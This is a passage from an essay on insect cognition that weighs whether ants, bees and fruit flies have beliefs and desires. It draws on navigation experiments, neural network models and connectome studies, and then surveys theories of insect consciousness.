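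A later experiment contradicts this last claim. The experimenters used an orange filter to remove the ultraviolet light that the polarisation compass needs, and screens to hide the sun. Ants that had learned the direction of a feeder with either compass could then follow it with the other. Knoll and Rey's best example of available information going unused is therefore doubtful. They also cite an Australian desert ant that ignores cues which would help it recover in other circumstances, but the general claim that ants cannot recover from error looks too strong. *The balbyter ant Camponotus fulvopilosus combines several navigational strategies to support homing* describes ants of a different genus, which forage close to the nest. When experimenters moved them half a metre sideways, they set off towards where the nest should have been, then curved towards its actual position after about 50 to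 65 centimetres.

Even *Cataglyphis* responds to error, since the repeatedly displaced ants shifted their searches towards the nest after a single mistake. Knoll and Rey could say that this takes no awareness of being wrong about the world, because the adjustment depends on a mismatch between two internal quantities, the stored vector and the running total on arrival. But people also discover their mistakes through such mismatches. Someone who walks up to the wrong house notices because what she sees doesn't fit what she remembers. She can use that discovery in many more ways than the ant can, such as by checking the address or asking a neighbour, but this doesn't show that her memory was about a house and the ant's vector was about nothing.

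The ant's variety of instruments also favours Gallistel. It measures distance by visual flow as well as by counting steps, and it has several compasses for direction. If it had only a step counter, we could say that its state tracks steps and leave distance out of the explanation. But these signals share the distance or the direction that they measure, and it is hard to describe what the ant does with them without mentioning either. Dhein makes the related point that biologists looked for a measure of distance that would hold up in many environments, and that talk of information about distance helped them decide which mechanisms to look for.

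Some accounts of representation are so generous that even the governor that regulates a steam engine has representations. Dhein replies that philosophers shouldn't reject an account just because it conflicts with their intuitions about simple systems. But if ants represent things only in a sense that also applies to governors, that doesn't tell us whether ants have beliefs. Knoll and Rey's test is useful here if we treat it as a matter of degree and ask how far an error can be corrected and which of the animal's systems can correct it.

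### What the systems share

Andel and Wehner's reversed vectors show how separate two guidance systems can be. The ants followed landmarks to the nest more than once, so their visual guidance was working well. But their path integrator kept updating, and as soon as it controlled their steering, they walked away from home. Other experiments have shown that familiar landmarks can override the integrator without resetting it. Only cues inside the nest reset it to zero.

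Yet the systems combine when the ant chooses its course. Lebhardt and Ronacher (2013), in *Interactions of the polarization and the sun compass in path integration*, put the two sky compasses in conflict. Ants walked to a feeder through a 7.5-metre channel, under a polarising filter but with the sun in view. The filter and the sun indicated different directions, and the difference changed with the time of day. The experimenters then released each ant under the open sky on a distant test field and noted its heading 3 metres from the start.

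Most of the ants took a course between the two directions. To measure the influence of each cue, Lebhardt and Ronacher compared each ant's deviation from the polarisation direction with the size of the conflict. A slope of 0 would mean that the ants had ignored the sun, and a slope of 1 would mean that they had followed only the sun. Across six arrangements and more than 300 ants, the slopes were between 0.37 and 0.55. So with a conflict of 100 degrees, an ant would head roughly 37 to 55 degrees away from the polarisation direction. This doesn't fit well with Wehner and Müller's view that polarised light dominates, though an artificial pattern with a single orientation may influence ants less than the natural sky does.

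Ants also average path integration with remembered views. *A decentralised neural model explaining optimal integration of navigational strategies in insects* weights the views by how familiar the present scene is, and path integration by the length of the home vector. Length is a reasonable guide to reliability. If an ant is wrong about its position by 1 metre, its estimate of the nest's direction may be off by 27 degrees when the nest is 2 metres away, but by only about 1 degree when it is 50 metres away. The error in position grows on longer trips, but the direction still becomes more certain as long as the error grows more slowly than the distance.

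The ant that was carried 20 metres east has a home vector of 217 degrees. If there were landmarks, its remembered views might point it along the correct course of 231 degrees. We can treat each system as an arrow whose length is its weight, with the ant following the sum of the two. With equal weights, the ant would head along 224 degrees. If the views had three times the weight of the home vector, it would head along 228 degrees.

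The weights also change with experience. *How to Navigate in Different Environments and Situations* describes Australian desert ants that learned a new panorama. After one exposure they could use it to find their way home, but they followed the home vector when the two conflicted. After repeated exposures they followed the panorama instead, though its influence faded over time. The weights need not be optimal. Shaverdian, Dirlik and colleagues (2022), in *Weighted cue integration for straight-line orientation*, found that dung beetles add the sun and wind cues as vectors rather than switching between them, but don't use the weights that would make the best use of both.

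Averaging of this kind is weak evidence against the argument from modularity, because the path integrator and the visual system can each affect the ant's course without either learning anything from the other. In the same way, two people who pull a cart with separate ropes will move it in a direction between their two pulls, even if neither knows where the other wants to go. In the decentralised model, the two systems need to share little. The model represents each direction as a bump of activity in a ring of nerve cells, wider when the direction is less certain, and the rings combine the bumps without any separate memory of how reliable each cue is.

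The averaging partly answers Aguilera Dreyse's doubt that an insect's modules share a format. For the ant to average the systems' directions, those directions must be in some common form, at least by the time they reach the steering. This is much less than a concept the ant could use in new thoughts, but more than we would expect from the comparison with the heart and lungs.

The two compasses are more closely connected, because both contribute to the running total. An ant that has seen the sun and the polarised sky has one home vector that depends on both, and it can act on that vector later. The ant therefore pools information from the two compasses, though only about a single quantity.

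The way ants use odour better supports the view that they have minds. Buehlmann, Hansson and Knaden (2013), in *Flexible weighing of olfactory and vector information in the desert ant*, report that ants on the way home respond to the plume from a nest only when path integration indicates that they are nearly there. This protects them, because they cannot tell their own nest's plume from another colony's, and *Context-dependent influence of path integration on nest plume following in desert ants* notes that aggression between colonies is high. On the way out, the same ants follow the smell of food whether or not they are near the feeder they know.

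So information from the path integrator determines whether an ant acts on a smell, and its effect depends on whether the ant is going out for food or coming home. Unlike averaging two compass directions, this resembles combining a belief about where one is with a desire to get home. But two fixed rules, one for each half of the journey, could also explain it, and the evidence so far does not rule that out. Experimenters could test this by giving the ants a new reason to ignore a smell, for example by making a food odour lead reliably to a trap near one feeder but not near another. If the ants learned to use their position to decide when to follow that odour, the connection between position and smell would be more flexible than a fixed rule about nests.

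## Bees that use one memory for several goals

Desert ants seem to combine where they are with what they are doing, but two fixed rules might explain how they respond to smells. Honeybees are a harder case for the argument from modularity, because a forager appears to use the same stored information for different purposes. Once she knows where some nectar is, she can fly to it, fly home from it, dance to tell other bees about it, or ignore it because it is too far away. Carruthers thinks this requires literal beliefs and desires. His argument is about how the bee's information is organised, so he need not assume that anything that behaves cleverly has a mind.

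### How beliefs and desires combine

Carruthers first asks what an animal needs in order to have a belief-desire architecture, an organisation in which distinct information states and goal states combine, according to their contents, to select actions. He requires that these states really exist. Predicting behaviour by supposing that they do is not enough, since we can predict a thermostat by supposing that it wants the room to be warm. Beliefs must be a different kind of state from desires, and each belief or desire must be separate enough from the others that one particular pair can cause one particular action.

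These states must also have parts. Someone who believes it will rain here today may decide not to water her plants. If she believes it will rain here next week, or in another town today, she will probably water them. The three beliefs share most of their parts, and the part that differs changes what she does.

To show that bees meet these conditions, Carruthers imagines nectar 200 metres from the hive, 30 degrees west of the sun. The bee's two flights then depend on a pair of simple inferences.

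| | Flight out | Flight home |
|---|---|---|
| Stored belief | Nectar is 200 metres from the hive, at 30 degrees west of the sun | The same |
| Where she believes she is | At the hive | At the nectar |
| What she wants | Nectar | The hive |
| What she does | Flies 200 metres at 30 degrees west of the sun | Flies 200 metres at 210 degrees west of the sun |

At noon in the northern hemisphere the sun is due south, so the bee flies out on a compass bearing of 210 degrees and home in the opposite direction, on a bearing of 30 degrees. The general rule is that if she is at one place, wants something at another, and believes it lies a certain distance away at a certain angle from the sun, she flies that distance at that angle. To apply this rule on the way home, she first has to reverse the stored belief by swapping the two places and adding 180 degrees to the angle.

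One objection is that a bee could follow a dance to nectar without having to combine a belief about nectar with a desire for it. A returning forager dances a figure of eight on a vertical surface inside the dark hive. The angle between her run through the middle and the vertical corresponds to the angle between the food and the sun, and the number of times she waggles indicates the distance. The dance doesn't indicate what the food is, which the other bees learn by sampling what she has brought back. The taste of nectar might therefore just trigger a routine for flying wherever the dance indicates.

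Carruthers replies that bees weigh distance and quality together. Foragers are less likely to dance for dilute food, or for the more distant of two equally good sources, and they dance less in the evening or when a storm is coming. Bees that follow a dance ignore even rich food if it is too far away. Information about the food and its distance must therefore be combined before the bee decides. But a very simple mechanism could do this. The bee could make the same choices by comparing a threshold with a score that rises with the amount of sugar and falls with distance.

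An observation by the biologist Thomas Seeley is harder to explain this way. He studied bees whose feeding site had run out near the end of the day. The next morning, a few of them went back now and then to check it. The rest waited on the dance floor and did not respond to dances for other sites, but when a dancer indicated their old site, they flew out to it. Carruthers concludes that they remembered the site used to have nectar, and that the dance updated this belief. If so, the bees compared a place they knew from their own flights with one that another bee indicated. However, a dancer may also bring back a familiar smell, which might be enough to send a waiting bee to the place she remembers. Experimenters could test this with dancers that carry the familiar smell but indicate a different place.

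### Five modules or one calculation

Carruthers considers whether a bee could do all this without beliefs and desires. She might have a subsumption architecture, Rodney Brooks's robot design in which layers link sensing directly to action. In a bee, this would mean a separate module for each kind of behaviour, running all the way from the senses to the muscles. Carruthers counts at least five:

- scouting from the hive
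- returning to the hive
- deciding whether to dance, and dancing
- returning to a known source of food
- following a dance and flying to the food it indicates

Every one of these modules would have to calculate distances and directions. The directions need constant correction because the sun moves. If it moves 15 degrees west in an hour, nectar that was 30 degrees west of the sun at noon is only 15 degrees west of it at one o'clock. Each module would therefore need access to a clock and a record of the sun's course. Since brain tissue uses a lot of energy, Carruthers finds it "wildly implausible" that bees would carry five copies of the same machinery. He concludes that they have one group of systems that produce information about where things are, another group that produce goals, and a practical reasoning system that combines the information with the goals.

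The argument is strong against five sealed modules, although animals do sometimes duplicate systems. Desert ants, for example, appear to have two measures of distance, each with its own memory. A bigger problem is that Carruthers considers only two possibilities. A bee could have one module for distance and direction that serves all five kinds of behaviour, like the "horizontal" modules that Bryson describes in robots. Simple switches could control which behaviour uses it at a given time. This would save just as much brain tissue as a system for practical reasoning. We would then have to decide whether a shared module with switches already amounts to beliefs and desires.

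### A network without a map

In *No Need for a Cognitive Map*, Cruse and Wehner (2011) built something close to this arrangement. They simulated a foraging insect with an artificial neural network whose separate memories exchange no information, and tested how much of the behaviour of real ants and bees it could reproduce.

The network's path integrator holds a current vector, which represents the simulated insect's position relative to the nest. When the insect finds food, the network stores a copy of this vector as the food's location. To return to the food, the network subtracts the current vector from the stored one and steers by the difference until the two are equal. To go home, it steers until the current vector is zero.

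Motivation units control which memories can affect steering. The main units come in pairs that inhibit each other, so only one of each pair stays active. These pairs determine whether the insect forages or stays in the nest, heads out or home, and aims for food source A or B.

The landmark memories are much more specialised. Each memory of a landmark along a route provides a compass direction when the insect nears it, but only if the insect is heading for one particular destination. In one simulation, the insect does not respond when it passes a landmark on its way home that it had learned on the way out. Other memories store the views around the nest and the food sources and guide the last part of each trip. All these memories compete for control, and usually only one has control at a time. An active landmark memory completely suppresses the path integrator.

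This network lets an insect take short cuts along routes it has never travelled. Suppose food source A is 300 metres north of the nest and B is 400 metres east of it. The insect goes to A and finds nothing, so the unit for A weakens and the unit for B takes over. The active stored vector is now 400 metres east, and the current vector is 300 metres north. The difference is 400 metres east and 300 metres south, which gives a course of 500 metres on a bearing of about 127 degrees, straight to B.

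Cruse and Wehner's network produces such short cuts without comparing the two stored locations. The position of A affects the calculation only because the insect has just travelled there. Many researchers have treated such short cuts as evidence of a cognitive map, a single representation of where the places an animal knows lie relative to one another. To distinguish the two explanations, Cruse and Wehner propose catching the animal as it leaves the nest and carrying it to A, so that its current vector is still zero. Their network would then send it 400 metres east, to a point 300 metres north of B. An animal with a map could recognise A, subtract one stored location from the other, and go directly to B.

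The network also casts doubt on Carruthers's pair of inferences. If we call the stored vector M and the current vector C, the insect steers by M − C on the way out and by 0 − C on the way home. When it reaches the nectar, C equals M, so the course home is −M. Carruthers gets the same course by adding 180 degrees, but the network does so without reversing the stored vector. A bee flying home from nectar she has just reached therefore need not be using her memory of where the nectar is.

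She would need such a memory if she had lost her current vector, and there is evidence that bees have one. In *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*, Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024) found that bumblebees foraging on foot keep several vectors in long-term memory at once and can recall them at a familiar place to find their way home. The stored food vectors in Cruse and Wehner's network cannot guide an insect home, because the network switches them off whenever the insect is heading home. Recalling the right vector at a familiar place is much closer to what Carruthers describes, although a bee might store a separate vector for each direction of travel instead of using one for both.

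Cruse and Wehner's network still supports part of Carruthers's point. Its goals are separate from its information, and it uses a single path integrator for the trips out and home, so it doesn't duplicate the calculation. The unit for source B is simply wired to the memory of B, so the network selects a memory without matching a desire for nectar with a belief about nectar. But the course the insect then takes depends on the vector stored in that memory. The landmark memories don't support Carruthers's point, since each one serves a single destination. He therefore seems right that a bee's behaviours share information, but they could do so through something much simpler than a general system for practical reasoning.

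Some philosophers think his standard for having a mind is too easy to meet. Calvo Garzón argues in *On the Cognitive Architecture of Insects and Other Information-Processing Systems* (2008) that if bees have minds by this standard, so do plants. Some plants turn their leaves during the night to face the coming sunrise, and keep doing so for up to four days without tracking the sun by day. They seem to store information about something that is absent, as bees do when they estimate the sun's position in the dark.

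To reach this conclusion, Calvo Garzón replaces Carruthers's demand for separate, structured states with a weaker one that lets information be spread across a whole network. He thinks Carruthers has no good reason to insist on the stricter version. But even if we grant this, Carruthers's argument depends on an animal that uses the same information for different goals, and the leaves use theirs for only one response. The example of the leaves is a good reason not to count every stored representation of an absent thing as a belief.

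### Lost bees on the radar

If bees have a cognitive map, their information is more integrated than in Cruse and Wehner's network. According to *Emergent spatial goals in an integrative model of the insect central complex* (2023), an animal with a map would link its memories of what places look like to the coordinates that path integration provides. A familiar view could then restore the vector for that place, and a vector could bring back the view. The paper's model navigates successfully without either ability. The paper also notes that nobody has found cells in insects comparable to those that support the case for maps in vertebrates.

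Modellers can explain much of what bees and ants do with only three components: path integration, stored vectors, and a memory for views that registers how familiar a scene is. The stored vectors all start at the nest and use the same compass, so together they contain the relative positions of the food sources. The views have no coordinates, but an insect that recognises one can turn to face the way it faced when it stored that view, and set off without any information about where it is. Finding the way home from an unexpected place therefore does not show that an animal has a map.

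An early claim that bees have a map came from James Gould, who reported in 1986 that bees he had carried to a new place in a dark box flew straight to a feeder they knew, provided there was a prominent landmark where he released them. Other scientists found this hard to repeat. Carruthers also uses an experiment on a lake, in which Gould and Gould trained one group of bees to feed from a boat in the middle of the lake and another to feed on the shore, at the same distance from the hive. When the experimenters made both sugar solutions much richer, both groups danced. Many bees flew to the shore, but none flew out over the lake, as if they had compared the dance with a map and rejected it. More bees set out over the lake as the experimenters moved the boat towards the far shore.

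Carruthers reports that a later study of how bees measure distance happened to produce the same result. But when Wray and colleagues repeated the test in 2008, bees that had followed dances for food on the water did leave the hive to look for it. The lake experiment is therefore weak evidence that bees check dances against a map.

In 2005 Randolf Menzel and colleagues used radar to follow individual bees. As Cruse and Wehner describe the experiment, the bees had three to six days to learn the area around the hive, and then learned to visit a feeder, for example to the east. After the bees had fed, the experimenters caught them and released them somewhere else, for example north of the feeder. The bees flew west, which would have taken them home from the feeder, and then searched in widening loops. Eventually most of them stopped searching and flew directly towards the hive. Some flew to the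 feeder first and went home from there.

Cruse and Wehner's network can reproduce the flights to the hive. They gave the simulated bee seven landmark memories for the way home, and it searched until it came near one of those landmarks by chance, then followed the remembered direction. The flights to the feeder are harder to explain. They suggest that the motivations to go out and to come home both become active and alternate, but admit that they cannot explain why a bee in this situation would be motivated to go out.

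Carruthers thinks only a map could explain the flights to the feeder, because the bees would have had to calculate a new course from wherever they recognised a landmark. However, he describes the bees as about to leave for the feeder, whereas Cruse and Wehner say the bees had just fed. The difference matters because bees setting out for food had the best reason to take a short cut to it, yet the experimenters did not see bees caught at the hive exit do so.

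In 2014 Cheeseman and colleagues, including Menzel, tried to rule out the explanation that bees recognise a landmark and recall a compass direction home. A bee needs her internal clock to read directions from the sun. The sun moves 15 degrees an hour, so if her clock is three hours slow, her course will be wrong by 45 degrees. The experimenters shifted the bees' clocks with a general anaesthetic and released them in an unexpected place. Once these bees discovered that their first course was wrong, they flew home no more slowly or less accurately than bees whose clocks had not been shifted. Cheeseman and colleagues took this as proof that bees have a map.

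Cheung and colleagues replied in the same year that the evidence was still not convincing. If the bees could tell from the landscape where they were, they could also have used it to find the direction home. The experiment is evidence against the bees using a remembered sun-compass direction, which is how landmarks guide the insect in Cruse and Wehner's network, but not against their matching views.

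Wang and colleagues (2023) tested bees that had learned about a feeder only from a dance. The feeder was 388 metres from the hive, and the experimenters caught the bees on their way out and released them at the hive or at one of five other sites. Earlier tracking had found that displaced bees flew the distance and direction given in the dance, as if they had started from the hive. In the new experiment, their flights were biased towards the feeder's actual location. Menzel (2023), who took part in the work, discusses its several hundred radar-tracked flights in *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees*.

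This result is more important than another case of homing because, to head for a feeder she has never visited, a displaced bee would have to recognise where she is relative to the hive and subtract that vector from the one in the dance. Cruse and Wehner's network cannot do this, and the task is very close to the test they proposed. Menzel goes further and argues that bees retrieve memories of the landscape while they follow a dance, and so expect certain features on the way.

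But a compromise between two separate systems could produce a similar bias. If a feeder is 400 metres east of the hive and a bee is released 300 metres north of the hive, the dance directs her east, while familiar views might draw her south towards home. If both have equal influence, she will fly on a bearing of 135 degrees, only 8 degrees from the true course to the feeder, 127. Releasing bees at different distances would help to distinguish the explanations. From 100 metres north of the hive, the true course is 104 degrees, but an equal compromise is still 135. A compromise would then match the true course only if the views had less influence closer to the hive, whereas we would expect them to have more if scenes become more familiar there.

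Bumblebees that visit several flowers in turn do not seem to need a map. *Radar Tracking and Motion-Sensitive Cameras on Flowers* (2012) shows that learned flights from one place to the next can reproduce their routes, and the bees kept visiting a spot after the experimenters had removed its flower. *Navigating space and the developing mind* (2025) argues that short cuts never strictly proved that an animal has a cognitive map, even in the rat experiments that made the idea famous.

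The flights of displaced recruits are now the best evidence for a map in bees, but they do not settle the matter. Carruthers does not need them to, because a single vector from the hive to the nectar would be enough for his pair of inferences if the bee can use it for more than one goal. The dispute about maps concerns how much further this sharing of information between goals goes, in particular whether a bee can combine information she acquired on separate occasions.

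### What a bee can combine

The generality constraint requires a thinker to be able to recombine all its concepts. A scout bee can represent where each of two possible nest sites lies in relation to the colony, but she probably never represents where one site lies in relation to the other. By this standard, she seems to fail.

If the bee has a map, the relation between the two sites is already in it, and she never has this thought only because she has no use for it. People also never think most of what follows from their beliefs. If she has only separate vectors, as in Cruse and Wehner's network, she has no means of working the relation out, so she can't think something that her concepts seem to allow.

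Carruthers argues that a bee could have a mind even if she could not combine all of her concepts with one another. He agrees that humans can combine any of their concepts, but attributes this to a special ability to suppose things creatively. Children show it when they pretend that a banana is a telephone, and adults use it to think through possibilities. An animal that could not already form beliefs and make plans would have no use for supposing, so he concludes that minds must have come first. On his view, having a mind requires only that the parts of a thought can occur in some other thoughts. A bee that can think that nectar is 200 metres from the hive must also be able to think that something else is at that distance, and to think something else about nectar.

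Aguilera Dreyse (2011), in *Do honeybees have concepts?*, quotes a later version of this weaker constraint, from 2009. In this version, if a creature can think that *a* is F, then for some other concepts G and *b* that it could possess, it must be possible for it to think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. He objects that a module with a few built-in combinations would satisfy this. The module could use its concepts only in the roles set by its wiring, whereas a thinker should be able to use a concept in new ways. This is a fair objection to the wording, but real bees do more than the imagined module. They can learn that food is at a new distance and in a new direction and act on it straight away, although they are limited in the kinds of thing they can relate.

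Aguilera Dreyse makes much the same argument about the hive as about the colour yellow. Bees find their way by gravity and smell inside the hive and by the sun and sight outside it, apparently using different modules. One module might represent the hive as smelling of wax and the other as blue, and the bee could never put the two together. Carruthers accepts that each module may have its own internal language, but Aguilera Dreyse finds it hard to see how a bee could be a thinker without a single concept of the hive.

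The dance is a problem for this argument because it carries directions and distances between the outdoor and indoor systems. A forager learns a direction outside, relative to the sun. Inside the dark hive, she converts it into an angle relative to gravity. The bees that follow her dance convert it back and fly by the sun. So whatever the modules are like, the two systems cannot be as isolated as Aguilera Dreyse's example requires, and he allows that a modular mind with some way of integrating its modules might escape his objections. We still cannot infer that the bee has a single concept of the hive, since the systems might share only a direction and a distance.

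Bees also seem able to transfer what they know about objects from one sense to another. Solvi and colleagues (2020) trained bumblebees to tell cubes from spheres by rewarding them for only one of the shapes. Some bees learned in the dark, by touch alone. Others learned in the light, where they could see the objects but not touch them. When the experimenters tested each group with the other sense, the bees could still tell the shapes apart. Solvi and colleagues concluded that bees have internal representations of shape that are not specific to any one sense.

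A bee could pass this test by detecting one feature with either sense, such as whether an object has corners, so passing does not show that she has a concept of a cube. Still, what she learned through one sense affected what she did with another, which is the kind of exchange that sealed modules would prevent. However, the bees had the same goal, finding food, in both training and the test. To connect a yellow flower with a yellow hive, as in Aguilera Dreyse's example, a bee would have to use what she had learned about flowers to recognise her home.

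## Central and local control in the fruit fly's wiring

A bee that learns a shape by touch and then recognises it by sight must pass information from one sense to another, but the experiment doesn't show where in the brain this happens. In the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, biologists can now look for such routes in a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that connect them. The map shows which parts of the nervous system receive signals from which others, how many steps separate a sense organ from a muscle, and which neurons several pathways converge on. If the fly consisted of sealed modules, few strong pathways would run between them.

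### Mapping the brain

*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) presents the first map of a whole adult fly brain, called FlyWire. The map contains 139,255 neurons from one female fly and 54.5 million synapses between them. Other scientists had already cut her brain into slices about 40 nanometres thick and photographed them with an electron microscope. Software traced each neuron from slice to slice, and people spent about 33 person-years correcting its mistakes. In their main analyses, Dorkenwald and colleagues counted two neurons as connected only if at least five synapses joined them, because software sometimes detects synapses that aren't there.

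Some routes through the brain are very short. A fly has three simple eyes on top of its head, which probably help it stay level in flight. Some of their light receptors connect directly to a pair of neurons that run from the brain down into the body. Routes from different eyes also converge on another pair of neurons, which help to move the neck. These neurons receive about half their input in the brain from the simple eyes (57 percent on the left, 44 percent on the right) and also receive strong input from the large compound eyes.

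Dorkenwald and colleagues also modelled how signals might spread from each sense. They started with the neurons of one sense, such as taste, and added other neurons step by step. The more of a neuron's input came from neurons already included, the more likely the model was to add it. The model could reach almost every neuron in the central brain from any sense.

This is weaker evidence against sealed modules than it seems, because in a network this dense almost every neuron is a few steps from every other. A typical neuron within the brain sends signals to 13 others. If none of those targets overlapped, a signal could reach 13 neurons in one step, 169 in two and 28,561 in four, and only 32,388 neurons lie wholly within the central brain. To judge whether the modules are sealed, we need to know how strong the connections are.

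### Local loops

In *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026) estimated this for the brain and the ventral nerve cord together. The cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, has about 20,000 neurons, compared with 140,000 in the brain, and contains the motor neurons for the legs and wings. The researchers imaged 7,010 slices of another female, and 155 people corrected the software's tracing over about three and a half years. A first version of the map came out in 2025.

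They then calculated how much each neuron could influence every other. Suppose neuron A supplies 20 of neuron B's 100 input synapses, and B supplies 10 of neuron C's 100. A's influence on C through B is then 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The full calculation combines all routes from A to C, so the result is high if there is one short, strong route or many weaker ones.

Bates and colleagues found that sense organs in the same part of the body have the strongest influence on most groups of neurons that control muscles, glands and internal organs. The motor neurons of the pharynx, for example, respond mainly to sensors in the pharynx. When the pharynx moves, it changes what those sensors detect, which affects the next movement. More distant sensors have a weaker influence. Signals from the crop, where the fly stores food, could slow its swallowing if the crop fills too quickly.

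Long neurons running between the brain and the cord coordinate these loops. Bates and colleagues sorted them by their connections and matched many of the groups to behaviours such as walking, grooming, feeding and escape. Some groups can recruit or suppress others. One neuron in the escape group seems able to stiffen all the legs and suppress walking, so a fly that feels a threat would brace itself and stay put. Bates and colleagues compare this organisation to a subsumption architecture, the robot design that Carruthers considered and rejected for bees.

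The sorting is not evidence of modules, because a method for finding groups will usually find some. The functions are mostly inferred, since biologists already knew the functions of only 9.3 percent of these long neurons. The finding that influence is stronger within a body part than between body parts is better evidence, because body parts don't depend on how anyone sorts the neurons.

Bates and colleagues also argue that if the brain only issued commands, a few descending neurons might be enough, but they counted 1,316, more than the 1,031 neurons that control muscles, glands and organs. This argument is less convincing, because a central controller that gave detailed orders would also need many channels.

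Local control in the cord helps explain what an insect can do without its head. A headless fly can stand, and it will groom itself if something touches its bristles. Even behaviour that looks emotional can survive the loss of the brain. Many animals stop trying to escape from something unpleasant after repeatedly failing, even once escape is possible. Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025) point out in *The exploration of consciousness in insects* that experimenters can produce this "learned helplessness" in decapitated cockroaches.

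So an observer who thought that a headless cockroach had given up hope would be crediting the whole animal with something its nerve cord does alone. The argument from modularity warns against this mistake. But these results don't show that the cord works alone when the head is attached. A person's spinal cord can pull her hand away from a hot pan, but she can also decide to hold on to avoid dropping her dinner.

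### Where information meets

Two regions of the fly's brain are the best candidates for where information from different sources comes together. The central complex tracks which way the fly is facing and helps it hold a course. The mushroom bodies store what the fly has learned about smells and other cues, including whether those cues predict something good or bad.

The central complex compares the direction the fly is heading with the direction it is trying to go. If the fly is heading 40 degrees east of north and its goal lies 70 degrees east of north, it has to turn 30 degrees to the right. Bates and colleagues took one type of cell that makes this comparison and traced its output to neurons that probably steer the fly in flight. This resembles a small belief-desire architecture, with the heading as the belief and the goal direction as the desire, though an autopilot makes the same comparison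 and only one quantity is involved.

The mushroom bodies connect what the fly has learned with what it needs. Klein and Barron (2025), in *Phenomenal interface theory*, describe how signals about the insect's internal state alter the mushroom bodies' output, so that smells associated with food attract it only when it is hungry. What the insect has learned about an object can affect whether the central complex turns it towards that object or away. We would expect its response to depend on its needs in this way if it combined something like a belief about food with something like a desire to eat.

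In Bates and colleagues' map, the central complex and the network that includes most of the mushroom bodies have unusually little influence on the neurons that control muscles and organs. They strongly influence only a small number of the long neurons that connect the brain and nerve cord. For the mushroom bodies, these are mainly neurons involved in walking and in steering on foot or in flight. Bates and colleagues conclude that the two regions supervise some of the fly's actions and that other circuits handle the rest.

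This position falls between Carruthers's general system for practical reasoning and the sealed modules he argued against. What a fly learns about a smell could affect both its walking and its flight, but much of its grooming and swallowing may depend very little on what it has learned.

### From a connection to its use

A connection between two neurons shows that information could pass between them, but not that the animal uses the connection. Bates and colleagues warn that their scores don't replace experiments. The scores don't distinguish signals that excite a neuron from signals that inhibit it, and one neuron may have little effect on another if the second needs several inputs at once to respond.

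The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of them since the 1980s. But *Light, heat, action*, a review of how neurons control fruit fly behaviour, notes that the map is not enough to explain what the worm does, because its experience and internal state change how well the connections work. Hunger has a similar effect on the fruit fly's mushroom bodies. The same pathway might guide a hungry fly and have almost no effect on one that has just eaten.

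Parts of the fly's nervous system may communicate even where a wiring map shows no connection between them. FlyWire includes chemical synapses but not electrical ones. Hormones can also carry signals through the body between cells that share no synapse. In Bates and colleagues' map, only 18 percent of the synapses have an identified neuron on both sides. Wiring also differs between flies. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* compared FlyWire with an earlier map of part of another fly's brain and found that strong connections were largely the same, but their exact strength was surprisingly variable.

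Experimenters have to interfere with a connection to find out whether a fly uses it. For example, they could teach a fly that a smell is safe, then silence the pathway from its mushroom bodies to the neurons that make it back away. If the fly began to retreat from the smell again, that would be evidence that its memory had been suppressing the retreat.

### A model of the moving animal

Barron and Klein (2016) draw a much stronger conclusion in *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness*. They argue that the insect brain combines information into a unified model of the animal moving through its surroundings, and that this is sufficient for subjective experience. They mean that there is something it is like to be the insect, even if it cannot reflect on its experiences.

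Barron and Klein extend a theory by the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker, who locates the basis of consciousness in the midbrain, an evolutionarily old region beneath the cortex. Merker thinks the midbrain can support experience even without a cortex. As *The search for invertebrate consciousness* explains, Barron and Klein compare the central complex to the superior colliculus, part of the midbrain. Both use input from several senses to model the moving animal, and both send signals to the systems that control its movements. Barron and Klein reason that if this is enough for experience in vertebrates, it should be enough in insects.

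Key, Zalucki and Brown (2021), in *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*, reject the theory this comparison depends on. They point out that rodents and primates lose little visual awareness when experimenters remove the superior colliculus, whereas people go blind after damage to the visual cortex. Merker had appealed to children born without most of their cortex, who still respond to some events around them. Key and colleagues reply that these children usually have some cortex left, and that people can show reflexes while unconscious.

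The experiments on the superior colliculus are evidence that it is not *necessary* for visual experience. Barron and Klein's argument requires only that the midbrain be *sufficient*, so the evidence from the children matters more. That evidence is hard to interpret, because when a child has both a midbrain and some remaining cortex, we can't tell which is responsible for any experience she has.

Key and colleagues propose a different requirement, that an animal experiences a stimulus only if its brain is aware of its own processing of that stimulus. They say this awareness requires internal models, arranged in levels, that predict the results of the brain's processing. They argue that the fruit fly lacks the connections for such models and conclude that it cannot feel pain. They don't claim to have proved that insects have no experience, and they concede that their model may be deficient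 and that knowledge of insect brains may be incomplete.

Key and colleagues wrote before either complete map was available, and both maps show a lot of feedback. In FlyWire, 524 neurons run from the central brain back to the regions that process vision, and half of the neurons in those regions receive at least five synapses from them. Bates and colleagues also found a neuron that could signal a turn to the central complex before the fly makes it. Neither result refutes Key and colleagues, since feedback need not carry a prediction, and predicting a turn is different from predicting one's own sensory processing. But anyone who claims that the fly lacks certain connections should now check the claim against these maps.

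Overgaard (2021), in *Insect Consciousness*, thinks the dispute about insects depends on whether consciousness requires particular neural structures. That doesn't quite fit Key and colleagues, who allow that another kind of brain might be conscious without a cortex if it performed the right computations. They disagree with Barron and Klein mainly about which computations those are, and mapping more neurons will not settle that.

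In their 2025 paper, Klein and Barron rely less on the comparison with the midbrain and start from the choices an insect has to make. A foraging bee must weigh nectar against pollen, save enough energy to get home, and avoid predators. Klein and Barron propose that her brain puts what she senses, the state of her body and what she has learned into a common form to estimate how good each possible action would be. They say they are assuming that activity in certain kinds of structure is sufficient for consciousness, and they try to work out what those structures do.

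Someone who rejects that assumption can still accept much of their account of how insects choose. If that account is right, it is more direct evidence about belief and desire than about experience, because it describes how an insect combines information and needs in one decision. Bates and colleagues' map suggests that such decisions would affect where a fly goes more than how it cleans its legs.

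### Executive functions in insects

Aguilera Dreyse required a rational agent to have a general system that can override its specialised ones. Psychologists who study such abilities in people call them "executive functions". Baran, Obidziński and Hohol (2025), in *Interpreting insect behavior through the lens of executive functions*, propose looking for them in insects. They concentrate on three: inhibition (holding back an automatic response), shifting (changing from one rule or task to another), and updating (keeping relevant information in mind and revising it).

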